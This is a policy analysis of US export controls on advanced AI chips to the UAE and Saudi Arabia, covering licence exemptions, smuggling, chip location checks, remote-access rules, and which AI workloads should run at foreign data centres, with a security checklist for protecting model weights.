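The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the approved recipients in the UAE. They include government agencies, G42, its company Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The licence exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and all the final users are on the list. Anthropic isn't on it, so it would need a licence to install its own chips in Abu Dhabi. Khazna isn't named either. The rule extends the American companies' approvals to their subsidiaries but doesn't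 generally do the same for G42's, so the exemption can depend on which G42 company receives the chips.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends them. To keep their status, the two must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define that term. According to Hindustan Times, Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42, but a change of shareholders wouldn't necessarily change who runs the data centres.

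Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't require the Defense Department's opinion.

The exemption may be easy to reverse. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) notes that the rule rewrites the licence requirement only for a less powerful class of AI chip. The most advanced chips still legally require a licence, and companies rely on BIS's statement that it won't enforce this requirement. A later administration could start enforcing it again.

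### From chips to megawatts

The May 2025 agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there, according to Just Security. In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain. Semafor reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 over four years.

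The October 2026 agreement between Humain and Nvidia, reported by The National, makes it possible to turn these limits into megawatts:

- 14 MW ÷ 6,000 Blackwell chips = 2.3 kW per chip
- 35,000 chips × 2.3 kW = about 80 MW
- 200 MW ÷ 2.3 kW = about 86,000 chips

The chips approved for G42 would therefore have filled only about two-fifths of the first part of Stargate UAE. Unless Oracle or OpenAI had their own licences, the site would have had far fewer permitted chips than it could power.

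The result depends on the type of chip. TrendForce's figure of 140 kW for a 72-chip server works out to less power per chip, but it leaves out some of the site's other equipment. Humain's planned Rubin chips need more power.

| Basis | Power per chip | 35,000 chips fill | Chips for 200 MW | Chips for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce's Blackwell server | 1.9 kW | 68 MW | 103,000 | 514,000 |
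| Humain's Blackwell chips | 2.3 kW | 82 MW | 86,000 | 429,000 |
| Humain's Rubin chips | 3.3 kW | 117 MW | 60,000 | 300,000 |

A licence that limits the number of chips allows a buyer to get more computing by waiting for Rubin. If the limit is on total computing power, as it was in the diffusion rule, newer chips use it up faster. Rubin chips do about 2.3 times as much computing per megawatt as Blackwell chips, so an allowance equal to 35,000 Blackwell chips would cover only about 36 MW of Rubin chips.

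At 2.3 kW each, the UAE's 500,000 chips a year would need almost 1.2 GW, more than Stargate UAE's entire capacity. G42's share would need about 230 MW. The larger framework therefore allowed enough chips to fill the first gigawatt, but the later approvals did not.

Licences stopped being the tightest limit at Stargate UAE after the July 2026 rule, but they could become so again. The remaining 800 MW needs about 240,000 Rubin chips, and on either G42's or Epoch AI's timetable, many would arrive after G42's approval expires.

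Export licences still limit construction in Saudi Arabia. Humain's target of 1.7 GW for 2027 would take about 510,000 Rubin chips if all of it were used for AI. That is nearly 15 times the number approved in November 2025, and more than the 400,000 that Humain expected to need over four years.

These approvals set upper limits and don't show how many chips have arrived. Al Otaiba gave no number when he announced the UAE's first delivery in May 2026. Humain planned to start installing its 6,000 Blackwell chips only in the last quarter of the year.

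### Smuggled chips

A company that can't legally buy advanced chips may still get them through a buyer that is allowed to. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, that would buy computing equipment for almost 100 MW, more than Humain's 35,000 chips would use. These are charges rather than convictions, and some of the equipment may not have been for AI.

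A common reply is that the newest systems are too big to smuggle. David Sacks made this argument in 2025, when he was President Trump's AI adviser. A rack with 72 chips weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so nobody could carry one out of Stargate UAE without the guards noticing. An inspector can also walk through the hall and count the racks.

This is a good argument about theft from a working site, especially one where an American tenant would notice missing computers. It is weaker for chips that never reach the site, because a buyer can give a false destination or resell the chips before installing them. Eight-chip servers, the type Humain has ordered for its first 14 MW, are also much easier to ship than a full rack.

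Counting racks would catch a large theft fairly reliably. If 14 of the 1,400 racks in the first part of Stargate UAE had gone missing, an inspector who checked 100 rack positions at random would have about a 65% chance of finding a gap, and one who checked 300 would have about a 97% chance. But the visit has to be a surprise. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would accept "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, criticises this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* because an operator with warning could prepare. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

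### Location checks

Chips can also help to show where they are. A trusted computer sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the computer measures how long this takes. Suppose a chip in Abu Dhabi answers a computer in Dubai within 2 milliseconds:

- 0.002 seconds × 200,000 km a second ÷ 2 = 200 km

The chip must be within 200 km of Dubai. A reply from Shanghai, more than 6,000 km away, would take at least 60 milliseconds.

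This location check can fail if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it on another machine in Dubai to respond in the chip's place. A slow network could also make a chip that is in the right place seem too far away. The safest sites for model weights would have isolated networks, so their chips couldn't respond to an outside computer unless the developer allowed a small, tightly controlled exception.

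The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written confirmation of this. Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud companies will have to verify the location of its chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

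According to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, the act would also make chipmakers tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a banned user. It might not lead to location signals, because as drafted it would also allow inspections or written assurances from companies. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It covers chips exported after the requirement is imposed, so the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would probably already have its chips.

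### Rented computing

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. Location checks and rack counts don't detect this, because every chip stays where it should be.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the law seemed to allow this. In 2023 the United States banned exports of these chips for Chinese companies, whatever the destination, but the ban didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. BIS had also advised cloud providers that computing services as such fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

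The November 2026 rule addresses this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives this as about 750 H100 chips. They would draw about 1 MW, or 0.5% of the power of the first part of Stargate UAE.

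A customer that stayed under the limit would struggle to train a frontier model. In 8-bit arithmetic, and at 40% of full speed:

- 12 million ÷ 8 = 1.5 million trillion, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second
- 1.5 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 10²⁶ ÷ 6 × 10¹⁷ = 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than five years

The customer could rent just under the limit from each of ten unrelated companies. The rule adds up computing across linked data centres, but the ten suppliers may not know about one another. The limit does more to prevent training than inference, because splitting one training run between the suppliers would be slow and awkward, while serving a finished model from all ten would be easy.

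An operator that starts providing this much computing to a Chinese company needs authorisation even if its chips arrived legally, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers services sold through an intermediary and services to customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies.

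G42 is on the approved list, so it can buy 100,000 chips without a licence. But approval doesn't override BIS's separate controls on how companies use chips, including the new limit, so G42 needs permission to rent more than about a megawatt of capacity to a Chinese company. The same limit applies to Nscale in Narvik.

Enforcement depends on customer screening. The supplier has to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the operator refuses to provide these records, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a banned use, according to Katten. Suppliers therefore can't easily claim ignorance, but the checks still start with what customers reveal about themselves. A Chinese company could hide behind a newly registered firm in Singapore or Dubai, with local directors and no obvious link to its parent.

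The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. These systems run on the same chips as other AI work, so an inspector would need activity records to tell whether a customer claiming the exemption was using the chips for recommendations.

A court might also find that BIS has exceeded its authority. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS's claim that the ban has existed since 2023 is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

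### Who checks

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE to monitor trade in sensitive American goods. In 2025 it had only about a dozen such officers worldwide, and they also check other exports, such as aircraft parts and machine tools. One or two people can visit a data centre and count racks, but they can't track all the customers of the Gulf's cloud companies.

Much of the checking therefore falls to companies with an interest in the result. Nvidia and the server makers screen their own buyers, and operators screen their own customers. G42 calls its own controls a "regulated technology environment". Morgan Lewis says of such frameworks in general that Emirati companies built them to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. If G42's staff both run the controls and keep the records, an official can't easily tell whether a clean record is complete.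 An American tenant or an independent auditor would need its own copy of the access logs, customer list and chip inventory.

There may also be disagreement within the American government. BIS (2026) announced that the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS, which now has to enforce it, may have supported it less than others did.

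Enforcement can be slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a large Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that Commerce agents investigated it for months. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its export blacklist about a year later, which is enough time to finish several large training runs. It did so on 23 November 2026, only after the case had become a public scandal, and says it followed proper procedure.

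### Cancelling an approval

The United States can respond to a breach by removing a company from the approved list, refusing it new licences or blacklisting it. None of these measures switches off chips the company already has, so the penalties take time to have an effect.

Conditions also work better if both sides know in advance what will happen when one is broken. In 2025 Just Security found it unclear what penalties the Gulf agreements allowed, what security information Washington would receive and who could use the data centres remotely. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the 35,000-chip approvals but has not published their full terms, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken them or what penalty it would face.

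War on the Rocks proposes automatic penalties in the contracts. If a banned supplier or person gained access to the site, the company's chip allowance would shrink until someone had verified a fix. This would help with small breaches, where a full cut-off would be disproportionate and officials might prefer to do nothing. The penalties would still require an inspector who could confirm the breach.

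Politics makes a full cut-off of chip exports less likely. The UAE gained its new status after carrying out dozens of airstrikes on Iran alongside American forces, according to Hindustan Times. An administration that rewarded a wartime partner with chips would hesitate to take them away over a few suspicious customers.

Washington's approval of chip sales to China weakens its case further. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, about 25 times as many as it had approved for either G42 or Humain six months earlier. The chips were less advanced, none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped deliveries of its model. But an Emirati official accused of a leak could fairly ask why the same government had been ready to let China buy chips directly.

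The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, and the White House has added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. That would give the remote-access limits a firmer legal basis than BIS's interim rule.

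The Senate has put this bill and the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both were still pending on 3 December 2026. That day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

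## Deciding which work may run at which site

American export rules decide who may receive advanced chips, but they no longer limit which models a developer may run on those chips. Governments and developers still have to settle that question, and they need to do so soon because builders had almost finished the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE by October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

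### Rules about place and size

Egan, writing for the think tank CNAS in 2025, would keep the most capable computing in the United States and its closest allies and offer other partners "subfrontier" amounts. Training at the frontier may produce unexpected and dangerous abilities, so she wants it to happen only where the United States greatly trusts the government. Outside the United States, she would rely only on Britain and Australia. The United States and Australia already jointly staff Pine Gap, a top-secret base in the Australian outback. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) argues that a government might need such a rule because companies tend to choose places with cheap power and generous incentives, including countries that may not share American priorities.

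Egan's rule depends on what counts as subfrontier, which is hard to pin down. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, suggested a threshold. If Saudi or Emirati companies acquired the equivalent of more than about 400,000 H100 chips within two years, they would be on track to build frontier-scale data centres. Counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, as the two researchers do, a 200 MW site would compare as follows:

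- 100,000 Blackwell chips × 2.5 = 250,000 H100s
- 250,000 × 2.3 = 575,000 H100s, if the site used the same power for Rubin chips

Upgrading to the next generation of chips would take the same building from well below the threshold to well above it. The threshold also goes out of date. The world's largest AI data centre reportedly had about 200,000 H100s when they wrote, fewer than the equivalent of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. Size is also a poor guide to the risk of theft, because a site much smaller than 200 MW can hold a complete copy of a developer's best model.

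The same pair divided the work differently in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025). They would let American companies run some Gulf data centres with local partners, but not their largest and most sophisticated ones. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. Developers that needed foreign energy could go to more reliable allies, such as Norway, Finland, Canada and Australia. The Carnegie Endowment has since argued that building in democracies is also safer, because authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so an AI race that they led would carry a greater risk of catastrophic accidents. This argument applies more strongly to Emirati control of frontier AI than to an American developer renting machines in Abu Dhabi.

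President Trump went furthest, saying on 20 November 2026 that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad because China would take them all. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) reports that he also compared the trend to the loss of chip manufacturing. But he then said companies could build abroad if they paid a "tremendous tax", according to Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*. Only Congress can impose a tax, and TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* notes that he hadn't discussed the idea with officials and that no such policy was in force.

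A complete ban would be easy to understand, and it would keep American weights out of the host's reach. But it would treat Finland, where Google plans to invest $15 billion, the same as Saudi Arabia. It might also miss the best-known sites, because G42 is building Stargate UAE and Nscale owns the Narvik site. A rule against American companies building abroad might not stop them from renting there.

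A ban would also send more projects to American communities that don't want them. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres this autumn and backed restrictions in all but one, according to Eurasia Review. Ten days after Trump spoke, *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) argued instead for global partnerships.

### Rules about work and conditions

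Brookings favours deciding case by case, based on the work, the country and the operator. This approach fits the evidence on theft best, because the danger depends on which model weights are at the site and who controls the building. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) similarly advises governments to choose where to rely on trusted partners and where to keep control at home.

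However, Brookings has so far published only a scoping paper. It planned to develop the framework over the nine months from August 2026, so the first buildings in Abu Dhabi and Narvik may open before the framework is ready. Enforcing any rule of this kind also requires checking what the machines are doing, since a tenant can switch them from serving users to training models.

Another group of proposals would deepen ties with the Gulf states in return for security guarantees. Supporters argue that these states have the money and energy to build data centres anyway, and that China will help them if the United States doesn't. Egan doubted in 2025 that China could do so soon, because it couldn't make enough advanced chips even for itself. But a Gulf state might prefer weaker chips to none.

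Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want companies that receive many chips to guarantee that they will cut financial ties to China, remove Chinese equipment, report where the chips are and ask permission before passing them on. They would also divide the chips among several companies, which would make it harder for a state to combine them for one huge training run. For large data centres, they propose the level of security that the American government expects of contractors handling unclassified data. That is a low standard for protecting model weights that an intelligence service might want to steal.

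These guarantees depend on enforcement. The American Security Project wants BIS to state exactly what Saudi and Emirati companies must do, and Congress to raise the agency's budget from $171 million to about $303 million so that it can check compliance. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips must be replaced every three to five years. The July 2026 exemption for G42 and others weakened that threat before anyone had publicly shown that the UAE was meeting its conditions.

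A War on the Rocks article proposes writing the conditions into a standard contract for every Gulf deal. The developer would keep frontier weights inside confidential computing hardware and record every access in logs open to American auditors. The contract would set automatic penalties for breaches and arrange for allied sites to take over if the Gulf site failed. Standard terms would make deals easier to compare and harder to weaken one at a time. But the article concedes that compliance "can look strict on paper yet fail in practice". Cutting a site's chip allowance after a theft also can't undo the theft.

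### One 200 MW block in four places

Suppose an American developer rents 200 MW of computers and can choose between four places:

- In Texas, an American company runs the whole site.
- In Narvik, Nscale owns the site and its subsidiary looks after the building.
- In Abu Dhabi, G42 owns the building and chips, while American companies run the computers.
- In Riyadh, a Saudi state company owns and runs everything except the developer's software.

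None of the proposals gives a verdict on each kind of work at each site, so the verdicts below are this author's judgement. "Allow" means the site needs only the protection a developer should have at home. "Conditions" means the site needs more protection because of where it is or who runs it. "Refuse" means no protection available today deals with the main risk.

| | Serving a released model | Research with an unreleased model | Training the next model |
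|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | **Allow:** the location adds no foreign risk | **Allow:** American police can search the building and arrest a thief | **Allow:** American officials could enter and stop the run |
| Narvik | **Allow:** independent courts limit what the state can demand | **Conditions:** a foreign company's staff look after the building | **Conditions:** American officials would need Norway's help to stop the run |
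| Abu Dhabi | **Conditions:** the host could get at the weights, so theft of the model must be tolerable | **Refuse:** the host could copy a model that no outsider can yet use | **Refuse:** the host could copy checkpoints and training methods |
| Riyadh | **Conditions:** the chip licence must first keep Chinese companies and equipment out | **Refuse:** the host could copy the model and works openly with Chinese technology companies | **Refuse:** the host could copy checkpoints and training methods |

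None of the four sites would stop the strongest state hackers, so "Allow" in Texas doesn't mean that the site is secure against them.

The condition for serving users in Abu Dhabi would rule out some models already on sale. Astra is one, because someone who stole its weights could try to unlock the hacking abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public. OpenAI should keep Astra's weights out of Abu Dhabi and serve Emirati users from another country. Those users would still get the most advanced models, as Larry Ellison promised, with only slightly longer delays.

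Egan observed in 2025 that Saudi Arabia, unlike the UAE, had not even claimed to be cutting its technology ties with China, and that Huawei was the main supplier of its 5G network. But the United States has more influence over a new site in Riyadh than in Abu Dhabi, because the chips approved for Humain in November 2025 would use less than 200 MW, and Washington could attach terms to approving more.

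War is a further argument against training in the Gulf, though none of the verdicts depended on it. Brookings points out that an agreement with the host can't guarantee a site's physical safety. A developer that serves users from Abu Dhabi should therefore plan for losing the site without warning.

Refusing research and training in the Gulf would cost a developer less than it seems, because it can rearrange its work. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its computing that year to serve users:

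- 1.9 GW ÷ 2 = 950 MW for serving users
- 200 MW ÷ 950 MW = 21%

OpenAI could have moved about a fifth of the work of serving its users to Abu Dhabi and used the freed chips at home for research and training. This approach works only if at least a fifth of users' requests go to models whose theft would be tolerable, and OpenAI doesn't publish that share. The approach also stops working as the foreign site grows. The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would have been more than OpenAI then needed to serve all its users.

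### Which verdicts would change

Every rule allows all three kinds of work in Texas. The other sites depend on which rule a government adopts:

| Rule | Narvik | Abu Dhabi and Riyadh |
|---|---|---|
| Egan | Serving allowed, frontier training refused, research unclear | Serving with conditions, frontier training refused, research unclear |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Probably all allowed | Some work with conditions, the most advanced refused |
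| Brookings | No verdict yet | No verdict yet |
| Closer Gulf ties | Not covered | All with conditions |
| War on the Rocks | Not covered | All with conditions |
| Trump's ban | All refused, if the ban covers renting | All refused, if the ban covers renting |

The rules differ most clearly on training in Narvik. Egan leaves Norway off her short list of countries for frontier training, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy name it as a safer choice than the Gulf. Egan's caution makes sense if a training run might reveal something that only the closest intelligence partners should know, but a developer can keep its test results at home. The machines need a well-guarded building and a government that would help in an emergency, and Norway could probably provide both. It therefore seems more reasonable to allow training there under conditions than to refuse it.

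The decision on whether to allow research in Abu Dhabi depends on how well confidential computing can withstand someone with physical access to the servers. War on the Rocks' contract relies on it to protect frontier weights, but the TEE.fail attack showed that current hardware has serious weaknesses. If independent experts had new chips in their own laboratory for a year and couldn't extract the secrets, the decision could change from refusing the research to allowing it with conditions.

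Three other verdicts could also change with a single fact:

- **Research in Narvik** depends on who controls the doors. If the contract lets Nscale's staff enter the machine hall without the tenant's escort, the verdict should be "refuse".
- **Serving in Abu Dhabi** depends on the same fact about Khazna's staff. With unescorted access, they could remove a server or tamper with one unobserved, and the tenant would have little chance of noticing.
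- **Serving in Riyadh** depends on the terms of a licence that the United States hasn't yet issued. If the terms don't cover Chinese customers and suppliers, the verdict should be "refuse".

The verdict on training in Abu Dhabi depends less on any one fact. Better chips would reduce the risk of theft, but another war could still destroy the site, and American officials would still need the host's consent to stop a training run by force. The verdicts on Texas are also firm, although a statewide halt to new data centres could leave the developer with nowhere to build. Eurasia Review reports that Gina Hinojosa made data centres an issue in this year's race for governor of Texas.

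### A checklist for an assessor

The developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own site. Abu Dhabi's government and energy companies are OpenAI's customers, and funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI therefore has a reason not to offend them. An independent assessor should get answers to these five questions before the developer sends model weights to the site, and return unannounced to check the answers.

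| Question | A good answer | A sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | The developer's staff in the home state, who renew each server's permission to run every day | A server keeps running after its permission has expired |
| Who may enter? | Only people on the tenant's list, with the tenant's guards escorting everyone else | The cameras show someone who isn't in the entry log |
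| Where are the backups? | On encrypted drives outside the region, with the keys stored separately | Staff can't restart the work elsewhere from the latest copy |
| What triggers withdrawal? | A written list of events, and a named person who must act on them | An event on the list occurs and that person grants an exception |
| How long does withdrawal take? | Minutes to stop the work, a day to erase the weights, and a tested plan for replacing the capacity | A drill takes longer than the plan allows |

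Daily renewal matters because a host might cut the site's outside connection before the developer could send an order to erase the weights. If the servers are set to erase the weights when permission runs out, they will do so without an order once the lost connection prevents renewal. This protects against a slow or careless host. Someone who already controls the hardware might copy the weights within the day or stop the servers from erasing them, which is another reason to keep unreleased models out of Abu Dhabi.

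The list of triggers should include a missing drive, a refused inspection, an unapproved Chinese customer or supplier, a secret order for data, and renewed fighting nearby. Each needs its own response and deadline. The developer might stop all work at the site within an hour if a drive is missing, but take a week to investigate an unapproved supplier. Without deadlines, managers will be tempted to wait, especially if thousands of customers depend on the site.

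Replacing the computers takes much longer than erasing the weights. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW fleet grew by 50% a year, adding 200 MW elsewhere would take about three months. At the pace of 2025, when the fleet roughly tripled, it would take just over a month. OpenAI would already have plans for those new chips, so it would have to delay other work or keep some capacity in reserve.

Governments can't force a quick withdrawal from a site by refusing export licences, because the chips already there keep running. The assessor should therefore ask for the result of a recent drill in which the developer shut down the site without warning its operator, moved the users elsewhere and erased every copy of the weights there.
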